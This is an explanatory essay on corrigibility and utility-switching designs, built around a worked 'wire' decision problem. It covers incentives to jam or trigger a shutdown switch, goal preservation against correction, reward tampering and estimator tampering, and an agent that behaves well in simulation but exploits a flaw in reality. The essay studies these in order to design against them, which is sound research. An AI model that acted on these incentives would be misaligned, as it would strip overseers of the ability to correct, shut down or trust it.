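# What an agent wants before its objective is chosen, in utility-switching designs

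## The setting: two objectives, one switch and a choice made beforehand

The standard model of an artificial agent gives it one fixed utility function. In a utility-switching design, a later event, such as a button press, an instruction or a distant measurement, can replace that function or determine what it is. The agent must act before the event as well as after it, and it may know that the event is coming. Depending on the standard it uses to choose its earlier actions, it may block the event, bring it about, be indifferent to it, or use up its resources while the old objective still holds.

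The *switch* is the event that changes the agent's utility function from u, the *present objective*, to v, the *coming objective*. The *base preference* is the agent's ranking of actions before the switch. A designer can build this ranking from u, v and probabilities in several ways.

People face a version of the same problem. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to charity once he retires. He likes the idea now, but the decision is binding, and he knows that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Standard decision theory does not specify which set of values he should use, and people's intuitions vary from case to case. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) gives three examples. In *Disney*, it seems foolish to pay £100 for a place on a twenty-year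 waiting list for a water park that you will no longer enjoy by then, so you should go by your later values. In *Immigration*, you can fix your country's immigration policy twenty years ahead, but you expect to drift towards views that you now reject, so you should go by your present values. In *Friendship*, you choose between a friendship that you will come to treasure and a dream job abroad, and both sets of values seem to count. The designer of an artificial agent has to write down a rule in advance, whereas a person can settle such cases one at a time.

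### Utility, and why its units are arbitrary

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of the outcome given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry and unencumbered has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

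If every utility is doubled and then increased by 1, the totals become 11 and 9, and taking the umbrella is still the better choice. Doubling the utilities doubles both totals, and adding 1 to each utility adds 1 to both totals because the probabilities sum to one. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any constant. But a change that only preserves the order of the outcomes can reverse the choice. Utilities of 4, 2 and 8 rank the outcomes as before, yet leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. A 20°C day in Bristol looks twice as hot as a 10°C day in Irkutsk, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50, so the ratio depends on the scale.

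The zero point and the size of the unit don't affect an agent's behaviour when it has only one utility function, but they matter once a designer combines two. Suppose v gives one point for each staple, and a programmer rewrites it to give a thousand. An agent that only maximises v behaves as before, but an agent that scores some possible worlds by u and others by v, and then averages the scores, now gives far more weight to the worlds with staples.

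There is no neutral way to set the exchange rate between utility functions. One proposal, the zero-one rule, gives every utility function's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man would then raise the utility of his lemon ice cream just by imagining ever more horrible scenarios, because they lower the bottom of his scale. Designers of artificial agents have more freedom than Pettigrew's decision-makers because they can stipulate a rate, but they must then accept the incentives it creates.

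### The three-step model

The usual formal setting comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁.
2. The agent makes an observation, o, which shows whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button. The probability of each observation, p(o ; a₁), may depend on the first action.
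3. The agent takes a second action, a₂.

A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent works backwards. For every combination of first action and observation it finds the best second action, A₂(a₁, o). It then chooses the first action that maximises

Σ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)), summed over the observations o.

A first action can therefore score well either by improving what the agent achieves after a given observation or by making a favourable observation more likely. The second route causes most of the problems, because it gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button.

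Soares and colleagues suppose that the programmers have two utility functions. The first, u, is an initial attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes. The second, v, rewards shutting down. In its simplest form, v gives a high constant if the agent's last action is a shutdown and a low constant otherwise. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a ready-made v is unrealistic, because a safe shutdown is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether an agent halfway through putting up a building should drop the heavy machinery at once or spend days dismantling what it has built.

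Shutdown is the special case in which v rewards shutting down. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the *switch problem* for any two utility functions. The agent should keep the switch working, even if it can rewrite its own code, and should neither cause nor prevent switching.

The most direct way to join the functions is to score a world by u if the switch does not happen there and by v if it does. The result is a *switch-conditional utility*. This function stays the same when the button is pressed, and the agent's observation of the button determines only which part applies. By contrast, if the programmers overwrite u with v, the agent may care only about u before the change. A switch-conditional utility is the simplest *meta-utility function*, which Yudkowsky's *Meta-utility function* defines as a preference framework composed of several simple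 utility functions. The definition covers both an agent that optimises different functions depending on a switch and one that learns the "correct" function from data about some ideal target.

Because the units of utility are arbitrary, any high constant above the low one produces the same behaviour once the button is down. But Soares and colleagues prove that setting that constant too low rewards some ways of preventing the press, and setting it too high rewards some ways of causing it.

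### What the designers ask for

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction, including shutdown and changes to its objective. For the shutdown button they set out five desiderata, which in plain words are these:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
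4. The agent builds *successors* (later versions of itself, or other agents) only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises u.

The second and third concern incentives, so a designer cannot meet them by leaving the agent's motives alone and adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because the agent would still gain from keeping its objective, and would therefore search for a form of interference that the penalties do not cover. They would rather build a system that has no reason to search for one.

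Researchers list the requirements differently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats a formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley as a leading one. Under it, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad then drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage its operators to stop it. The requirement about successors has been harder to meet than the others. The design in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) satisfies the other four but needs an extension to address successors. The main theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) establishes the same four for a single step.

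Thorstad also doubts that resistance is as natural as the literature assumes. The usual argument is that an agent can serve almost any objective better if it keeps running and keeps that objective. But an agent may have several final goals, including respect for human wishes, and a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thorstad's dog would like to eat what it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it once told to. This is a fair point about an agent that has already received the request, but it applies less to the agent's conduct beforehand. A dog that drops things on command might still learn to stay out of earshot. In the three-step model, the agent takes its first action before the observation, and a badly chosen base preference does its damage through that action.

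### Twelve units of wire

A small decision problem brings out the differences between designs. An agent values paperclips and nothing else, so u counts clips. With probability 0.5, a switch at midnight will make it value staples and nothing else, so v counts staples. The agent holds 12 units of wire, and each unit makes one clip or one staple if the agent takes its time. It has four possible first actions:

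- *Clip now*: turn all the wire into clips before midnight. Haste wastes 2 units, so this makes 10 clips.
- *Keep*: hold the wire until tomorrow and then use it for whatever the agent values by that time.
- *Jam*: spend 1 unit of wire on disabling the switch, and keep the other 11.
- *Press*: spend 1 unit of wire on setting off the switch, and keep the other 11.

The agent knows all these figures, cannot get more wire, and cannot turn clips back into wire. The chance of the switch is 0.5 whether the agent makes clips now or keeps the wire.

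| First action | Chance of the switch | Result without the switch | Result with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip now | 0.5 | 10 clips, 0 staples | 10 clips, 0 staples |
| Keep | 0.5 | 12 clips, 0 staples | 0 clips, 12 staples |
| Jam | 0 | 11 clips, 0 staples | cannot occur |
| Press | 1 | cannot occur | 0 clips, 11 staples |

One clip adds 1 to u and one staple adds 1 to v. This rate is stipulated, but the zero-one rule would also weight clips and staples equally here, because the best attainable score is 12 and the worst is 0 under both functions.

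The second and third desiderata are meant to exclude two kinds of interference, jamming and pressing. Keeping the wire leaves the switch alone and wastes nothing. Clipping now also leaves the switch alone, so it breaks neither desideratum, but if the switch happens, the agent will have no wire left for its new objective. This problem is easy to miss with a shutdown button, because an agent whose only remaining task is to shut down has little use for materials. If v needs resources, however, an agent can respect the switch and still use them up before it happens.

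After midnight the agent has an easy choice, as the objective then in force decides what to do with any remaining wire. Before midnight, the table does not settle anything until the designer supplies a base preference. The main candidates are:

- Judge by u, so that the agent ranks today's actions by the clips it expects, even in worlds where it will later want staples; if it also foresees how its later self will act, it is what Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, call a realistic agent.
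- Judge by whichever function will be in force, so that the agent counts clips in the worlds where it still wants clips and staples in the worlds where it has come to want staples.
- Judge by u with compensation, so that a *compensation term*, an amount of utility added at the switch, leaves the agent expecting neither gain nor loss from it.
- Mix the functions, so that the agent gives clips and staples fixed weights from the start and maximises the weighted sum.
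- Defer to a fact not yet known, so that the agent has a single fixed aim all along, such as making whichever product a sealed order specifies, and treats the opening of the order as news about what that aim requires.

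## Judging the change by the present objective, by the coming one, or not foreseeing it

Without compensation terms, a designer has three simple options for the base preference. The agent can score every future by its present objective, score each future by the objective it would have in that future, or plan as though its objective will never change. Everitt and colleagues define an agent of each kind and prove how it behaves when it can rewrite itself.

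In their model the agent acts at a series of time steps. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function (or the *policy*, the rule that selects its actions) that it will use at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, shrinks later utilities, so the agent adds up

(utility at this step) + γ · (utility at the next step) + γ² · (utility at the step after that) + …

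The agents differ in which function supplies these utilities and in which policy they expect to choose their later actions.

| Agent | Function that supplies the utilities | Policy expected to choose later actions | Incentive to rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | the present one | the one it will really have by then | against |
| Hedonistic | the one in force at each later step | either | in favour |
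| Ignorant | the present one | the one it has now | none either way |

### What each agent does to itself

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for making legal moves and winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command. Each step can yield at most 1, so no plan can total more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The command achieves that total without any chess. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its inflated score, and people may struggle to stop it.

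A realistic agent does not use the command, because it foresees that a later self with a constant score would have no reason to play well, and it judges that future by chess results. The general theorem is that if the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by that function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent considers a policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected utility than the old one, and the agent rejects it. The agent can still adopt a faster version of itself that behaves in the same way, and the designer doesn't need to penalise self-modification. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that rewrites itself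 only for a strict gain, a condition that Everitt and colleagues drop.

The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) relaxes this assumption and finds that an agent that optimises imperfectly can become exponentially less aligned as it modifies itself. Inaccurate knowledge alone doesn't have this effect.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, because it forecasts the same future whichever function it installs. It may therefore damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, which they count as self-modification. An ignorant rover could foresee the collision but not the bad decisions its damaged computer would then make.

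A realistic agent protects a mistaken objective as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns about human values, it will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

The wire problem is an example of this *goal preservation*. Judged by u, clipping now yields 10, keeping the wire yields 0.5 × 12 = 6, jamming yields 11 and pressing yields 0, so the agent jams the switch. It would leave the switch alone and keep its wire only if the chance of the switch were below one in twelve. Making the switch harder to disable wouldn't help much, because if jamming used up more than 2 units of wire, the agent would clip now, leaving no wire for the coming objective.

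Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal never makes an agent fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal when the failure occurs. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving desires even when they are chosen at random. The two conclusions are compatible, since a bias is weaker than a requirement. If the timing argument is right, it may not be irrational for an agent to disregard today a goal it will have dropped by tomorrow. But the argument offers little reassurance to a designer who has built a realistic agent, because that agent judges future outcomes by its present goal whether or not rationality requires it to.

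### Planning as though no change will come

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the same distinction to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the function is correct from then on. Two other squares flip the reward for a rock or a diamond between +1 and −1.

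An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. To prevent this, the designer can have the agent score its simulated futures by the reward function it has at the moment of choosing. But if its function changes, such an agent may undo its own work, pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds. This is *time-inconsistency*, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for it:

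- An agent that considers time-inconsistency expects its later actions to serve whatever function it has by then. It is the realistic agent under another name. On the grid it avoids the user and the two reward squares, and gathers rocks.
- An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if today's function will direct all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the reward squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

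The second agent has no reason to seek out the user either, so its good result depends on where the user stands.

These results rest on assumptions that can fail. One is that neither agent's reward function directly affects the rest of the world. If other parties could read an agent's function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that considers time-inconsistency, the results also assume that changes to its function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, it might tamper with the function just to learn from the user's reaction. The choice between the agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't recommend either one in general.

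Some standard learning algorithms plan as if nobody will intervene. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside. The robot may learn from this to stay indoors. They model an interruption as a different policy that temporarily takes over the agent. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it, its own policy tends towards what would be best without further interruptions.

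They prove that Q-learning, a common algorithm, has this property. For each state s and action a, a Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward. When it receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over the actions a′ available in s′.

The formula uses the best next action even if someone stops the agent from taking it. A robot halted in the rain may learn that halting there earns nothing, but it still values being outside as though it could carry the box inside.

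Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. Interruptions then lower its estimates for the states that lead to them. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, γ is 0.5 and the agent can earn 0.9 per step without being interrupted, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step by a route that passes through a state where an interruption may force a worthless action. That route is worth 2 without interruptions but no more than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix the problem by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from its own policy rather than the one forced on it. All these results require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, though their probability may rise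 towards 1.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning ignores every kind of interference with its actions, so it ignores self-inflicted damage as well as interruptions. They trained four algorithms on two small grids. On one, the agent could disable an off switch before a supervisor used it. On the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the repaired form of Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. An algorithm can behave well on both grids only if the designer treats one kind of interference as part of the environment and the other as something imposed on the agent.

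A third test gives a reason to prefer the algorithms that ignore interference. A supervisor simulated each agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward function. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both settings, so the supervisor caught it every time. Q-learning received less reward, but its behavior in simulation made the flaw easy to see.

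In the wire problem, an agent that doesn't foresee the change expects to make clips tomorrow whatever it does to the switch. It expects 12 clips from keeping the wire, 11 from either jamming or pressing the switch, and 10 from clipping now, so it keeps the wire. The designer wants this action, but the agent chooses it only because it yields the most clips. If pressing the switch added a unit of wire instead of using one up, the agent would expect 13 clips from pressing and would do it. If clipping now made more clips than waiting, it would clip now and leave no wire for staples.

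The same agent can't prepare for a switch it has been told about. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an interruption every night at 2 a.m. People would want the agent to put its tasks in order beforehand, which may need a completely different solution. According to Arbital, their analysis assumes an agent that can't modify itself, so it covers the incentive to block or cause interruptions but not whether an agent would keep the interruption mechanism when rewriting its own code.

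### Scoring each world by the objective in force there

Under the switch-conditional utility, with one clip worth as much as one staple, keeping the wire scores 12, jamming and pressing score 11 each, and clipping now scores 5. So the agent leaves the switch alone and saves the wire for whichever product it will want.

A hedonistic agent ranks the four actions the same way, but it would abandon all of them if it could install a function that gave a higher score for doing nothing. A designer can avoid this by making the switch-conditional utility the agent's one fixed function and having the agent judge realistically. The agent then has no reason to replace that function, by the theorem on realistic agents, though it may still have a reason to interfere with the switch.

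Whether it does interfere depends on the exchange rate. Suppose each staple counts for s points and each clip still counts for 1. The expected utilities are:

| First action | Expected utility | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip now | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Keep | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12s = 6 + 6s | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Jam | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Press | 11s | 5.5 | 11 | 22 |

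Jamming beats keeping when 11 > 6 + 6s, which means s < 5/6. Pressing beats keeping when 11s > 6 + 6s, which means s > 6/5. The agent keeps the wire only if s is between 5/6 and 6/5. Rescaling v can therefore turn an agent that disables the switch into one that triggers it, even though the agent makes staples after the switch for every positive s.

The safe range exists only because the agent loses wire by interfering. If jamming or pressing loses it k units of wire, the range runs from 1 − k/6 to 6/(6 − k). With a loss of 0.1 units, the range shrinks to roughly 0.983 to 1.017. If interfering loses no wire, only s = 1 avoids a positive incentive to interfere, and even then keeping, jamming and pressing tie.

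### A fixed payoff for shutting down

Soares and colleagues prove the same point for a shutdown button with a constant payoff, c, for shutting down. Suppose the agent can pay a price to make a press less likely, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. Write:

- q for the probability that nobody presses the button if the agent acts normally;
- δ for the amount by which interference raises that probability;
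- N for the utility, by u, that the agent gets if it interferes and nobody presses;
- χ for the utility, by u, that interference costs it in that case.

The expected gain from interfering is then

δ · (N − c) − q · χ.

The first term is the benefit of receiving N instead of c with extra probability δ. The second is the cost of interfering in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The total is positive whenever

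c < N − q · χ/δ.

By Theorem 1, for any costly action that makes a press less likely, some payoff is low enough to make the agent prefer that action. By Theorem 2, a high enough payoff has the same effect for any costly action that makes a press more likely. Soares and colleagues consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it.

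Suppose the midnight switch shuts the wire agent down, with a payoff of c regardless of how much wire is left. For jamming, N = 11, χ = 1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, so the agent jams whenever c is below 10. Keeping the wire is worth 6 + 0.5c and pressing is worth c, so the agent presses whenever c is above 12.

Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which here is 12. Keeping then scores 12 and jamming 11. Pressing also scores 12, because an agent that is about to shut down has no use for the unit of wire that pressing consumes. In this small problem, the balanced payoff gives the agent no reason to press or to avoid pressing. They note that a payoff close to the balancing value may be enough if interference takes a lot of resources, but that it must get closer as interference takes fewer.

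A fixed payoff also stops balancing the agent's incentives when its prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more as measured by u, while the payoff from shutdown is unchanged, so it has a reason to prevent a press. If its prospects get worse instead, it has a reason to cause one. Suppose the wire agent has a shutdown payoff of 12 and finds 12 more units of wire. Keeping is now worth 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 12 = 18 and jamming is worth 23, so it jams. If it instead loses half of its original wire, keeping is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 and pressing is still worth 12, so it presses. The designer would have to predict such changes when choosing the payoff, or use a compensation term that adjusts to them.

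A payoff that is correct at the moment of shutdown can still fail if the agent can avoid reaching that moment. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a system tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from the person's instructions what that reward is. Work on the Off-Switch Game had suggested that such systems have reason to accept shutdown, but Carey allows for programming mistakes. In these examples, the system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error leads the system to act in a way that loses the person 50, whereas the person can never gain more than 2. A hard-coded rule makes the system obey a shutdown order, but only in a state where the button works. If the system can't avoid that state, the person can secure an expected reward of 0.9. If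 it can, a faulty system does avoid it, and the person's expected reward is negative whatever instructions they give.

Carey then tries to remove the incentive by rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward brings the faulty system under control, but it also makes a sound system shut down, so the person gains nothing. Carey next sets the reward equal to what the system would expect to get by carrying on after reaching the button. If avoiding the button leaves a faulty system very slightly worse off, it goes to the button and shuts down when told to, and the person can again secure 0.9. If avoiding the button leaves it very slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware, it avoids the button and the person again expects a loss. The wire agent's choice at s = 1 is just as sensitive to a small change. If dismantling the switch added a unit of wire instead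 of taking one away, jamming would score 13 and keeping would score 12.

Carey also considers making the system exactly indifferent between avoiding shutdown and accepting it. Its preferred action would then often be undefined. The person could break the ties, but the system would have to defer to the person whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown. Carey points out that this defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

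## Compensation terms that make the agent indifferent to the switch

A fixed payoff for the switch goes out of date when the agent's prospects change. A compensation term avoids this because the agent calculates it from its own forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea from 2010 onwards and illustrated it with an example about charity in *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014).

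A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone offers to give £10 to the malaria charity so that the donor will give to Oxfam instead, the donor comes out ahead, because the Oxfam gift is worth something too. If the offer is £9, the new arrangement is worth 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, the same as the old one, so the donor has no reason to seek or avoid the deal. Armstrong applies the same reasoning to a change of values. The compensation at which Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer is the difference, by his present values, between what he would bring about as he is and what he would bring about as a murderer. No one could compensate Gandhi for that difference with money, but the designer of an artificial agent can compensate the agent by adding to its utility.

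### From a detonator to a formula

Armstrong's first report on the method, *Utility indifference* (2010), describes an AI wired to explosives and a person with a finger on the detonator. An AI that puts a low value on being blown up has a reason to take control of the detonator before it misbehaves. The designers could remove that reason by making destruction worth as much to the AI as successful misbehavior, but they would have to know how much that is. Armstrong's formula doesn't require this knowledge. It makes the AI indifferent to a chance event, X, such as a quantum measurement, and the designers connect X to the explosives.

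Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let E1 be those in which X happens and E0 those in which it doesn't, and let U(E1) and U(E0) be their average utilities, weighted by probability. The adjusted function equals u in E0. In E1 it equals

u(world) − U(E1) + U(E0).

The average over E1 is now U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0), so the two branches are worth the same. If the AI expects 100 without the explosion and 0 with it, every world with the explosion gains 100 points. The probability of X no longer affects any decision the AI makes before X, so the designers can make X almost certain. The AI still ranks the worlds within E1 in the same order, because each gains the same amount.

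The 2014 post extends the method to a change of objective. Write u→v for the event that the change goes through and u→u for the event that it fails. Before the change, the agent maximises u plus any constants left over from earlier changes. Afterwards it maximises

v + E(u | u→u) − E(v | u→v) + the earlier constants.

The first expectation pays the agent for the u it gives up, and the second takes away the v it is about to gain.

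Armstrong's first attempt instead subtracted E(u | u→v), the value of the changed future according to the old objective. This applies the donor's price literally, and it fails when v = u − 10. The agent would behave identically under both functions, so the two expectations of u are equal and the compensation is zero. But the change still lowers the agent's score by 10, so it resists. If v = u + 10, it would give up up to 10 points to bring the change about. The donor judges the whole deal by present values, but the agent's score is measured in v after the change, so the deduction must also be in v.

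The wire problem shows the same error. If the agent kept its wire and the switch happened, the first formula would give it 12 for the staples it makes plus 12 for the lost clips, a total of 24. If the switch didn't happen, it would get 12. The agent would press, because keeping the wire would average 18, while pressing would score 22, from 11 staples and compensation for 11 clips.

### The term in the three-step model

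Soares and colleagues build the corrected version into their three-step model. The agent's utility U is u if the switch doesn't happen and v + f(a₁) if it does, where

f(a₁) = E[u | no switch; a₁] − E[v | switch; a₁].

The first part is a bonus that removes the incentive to prevent the switch. The second is a penalty that removes the incentive to cause it. Write p for the probability of the switch after action a₁. The expected utility of that action is

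E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) · E[u | no switch; a₁] + p · (E[v | switch; a₁] + f(a₁)).

When f(a₁) is written out in full, the two expectations of v cancel, which leaves

E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) · E[u | no switch; a₁] + p · E[u | no switch; a₁] = E[u | no switch; a₁].

Both p and v have dropped out.

The definition is not circular, even though calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after the switch, which depends on U, and U contains f. The term f depends only on the first action, so by the time the agent chooses its second action, f is a constant that adds the same amount to every option. The agent's best second action after the switch is therefore whatever maximises v alone, so one can work that out first and then use it to calculate f.

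Soares and colleagues draw three conclusions:

- **Theorem 3.** If the agent observes the switch, it chooses its second action as a v-maximiser would. This follows from the fact that f is constant by then.
- **Theorem 4.** Of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher E[u | no switch; a₁]. It won't give up any u, however little, to alter the probability of the switch.
- **Theorem 5.** The agent chooses its first action exactly as a u-maximiser would if it believed that the switch would not happen. If the switch does not happen, it also chooses its second action as a u-maximiser would.

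Before the switch, the agent maximises only u and acts as if the switch will never happen. *Human Control* (2023) confirms that indifference methods remove the agent's incentive to influence the instruction, but notes that they give it no reason to preserve equipment it would need only for shutting down.

The agent's beliefs remain accurate, and it can put the chance of the switch at 99% while planning as if it were zero. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) argues against simply making an AI believe that nobody will ever push its button, because that proposition is hard to define in basic terms and false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system.

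The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the distinction achieves much. In comments on the 2014 post, he argued that the constants amount to giving the AI a wildly false belief that no change will go through, and that the same objections apply. Armstrong replied that the agent knows the change is likely but can't gain anything by using that knowledge. Armstrong is right about what the agent believes, but Theorem 5 supports Christiano on how it behaves before the switch. The compensated agent makes the same mistakes as one with the false belief. For example, it takes bad bets, and it manages the news by tying the switch to bad outcomes so that those outcomes drop out of its calculations.

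*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tests a similar correction in a simulated toy universe, where an agent can lobby people to change when they press its stop button. The correction compensates the agent for the lost utility and stops it from considering in advance how much utility it could get after a press. The agent lobbied without the correction but not with it. Keeping the agent corrigible in extended versions of the toy universe required additional measures.

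### The wire agent with compensation

In the wire problem, the agent's expected utility is the number of clips it would make if the switch didn't happen. As before, s is the number of points v gives for each staple.

| First action | Expected utility, E[u given no switch] | Compensation if s = 1 | Compensation if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| Jam | 11 | not needed | not needed |
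| Press, if it always succeeds | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Press, if it can fail | 11 | 0 | −11 |

With compensation, the agent keeps the wire for any value of s. With s = 1, the 12 staples it would make after the switch are worth as much as the 12 clips it would make otherwise, so the compensation is 12 − 12 = 0. With s = 2, the staples are worth 24, so the compensation is 12 − 24 = −12. Without compensation, the switch-conditional agent behaved well only when s was between 5/6 and 6/5.

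The term also adjusts when the agent's prospects change. If the agent finds 12 more units of wire, keeping is worth 24 and jamming 23. If it loses half its original wire, keeping is worth 6 and pressing 5. With a fixed shutdown payoff of 12, the agent jammed the switch after the same gain and pressed it after the same loss.

If pressing always succeeds, its value is undefined, because the formula depends on how many clips the agent would make if pressing failed, which has no chance of happening. Armstrong's 2010 report warns that the calculation then divides zero by zero, which is one reason it recommends tying the switch to a physically random event. In the 2014 post, the change fails with a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. That is enough to give pressing a value of 11, since an agent that pressed and found its objective unchanged would have 11 units of wire left for clips.

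Compensation doesn't rule out all interference. Like the uncompensated agent at s = 1, the compensated agent would be indifferent between jamming the switch and keeping it if jamming used no wire, and it would dismantle the switch to gain a unit of wire.

Its choice between using the wire now and saving it also depends only on u. A lemma in Armstrong's 2015 paper covers an agent that can raise u by a now or by b later, but whose objective will change in between. The agent chooses whichever gain is larger. Here a is 10 and b is 12, so the agent waits, even if the switch is almost certain and it will almost certainly never make the clips it is waiting for. Like the agent that doesn't foresee the change, it would use the wire now if that made 13 clips. Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, since indifference requires this, but says it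 may still be undesirable.

### Who calculates the compensation

In Armstrong's 2015 design, the designers write the formula for the compensation term, and the agent calculates its value when the signal to change arrives. The agent estimates how much utility it would have achieved under u and how much it will achieve under v, then adds the difference to its new utility function. The designers don't have to understand u in detail, but the utility the agent can produce must be bounded.

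The designers still have to specify which changes earn compensation, such as those resulting from certain conversations with certain people. A reader of the 2014 post objected that the agent would let a saboteur or a random fault rewrite its objective. Armstrong answered that it would resist any change outside the specified process, because it maximises U as a whole and only the specified process triggers the constants. The formula doesn't help the designers choose a good process, and if the criteria for changing are foolish, the agent will adopt foolish objectives without resisting.

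Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, stress that the calculation must use the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Suppose the wire agent wrongly expects to make 20 staples after the switch. If the compensation term deducts the correct figure of 12, the agent still expects to gain 8 points from the switch and has a reason to cause it. Deducting 20 leaves it indifferent.

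But this gives the agent a reason to tamper with its own estimates. Armstrong points out in *Double indifference is better indifference* (2016) that an agent that knows a change is coming gains from an estimator that exaggerates how well it would have done as measured by u and understates how well it will do as measured by v. If the wire agent altered its estimator to put its lost clips at 20 instead of 12, the agent would collect 8 extra points at the switch. It can't distort the estimator too badly, because it will have to use the estimator to plan afterwards.

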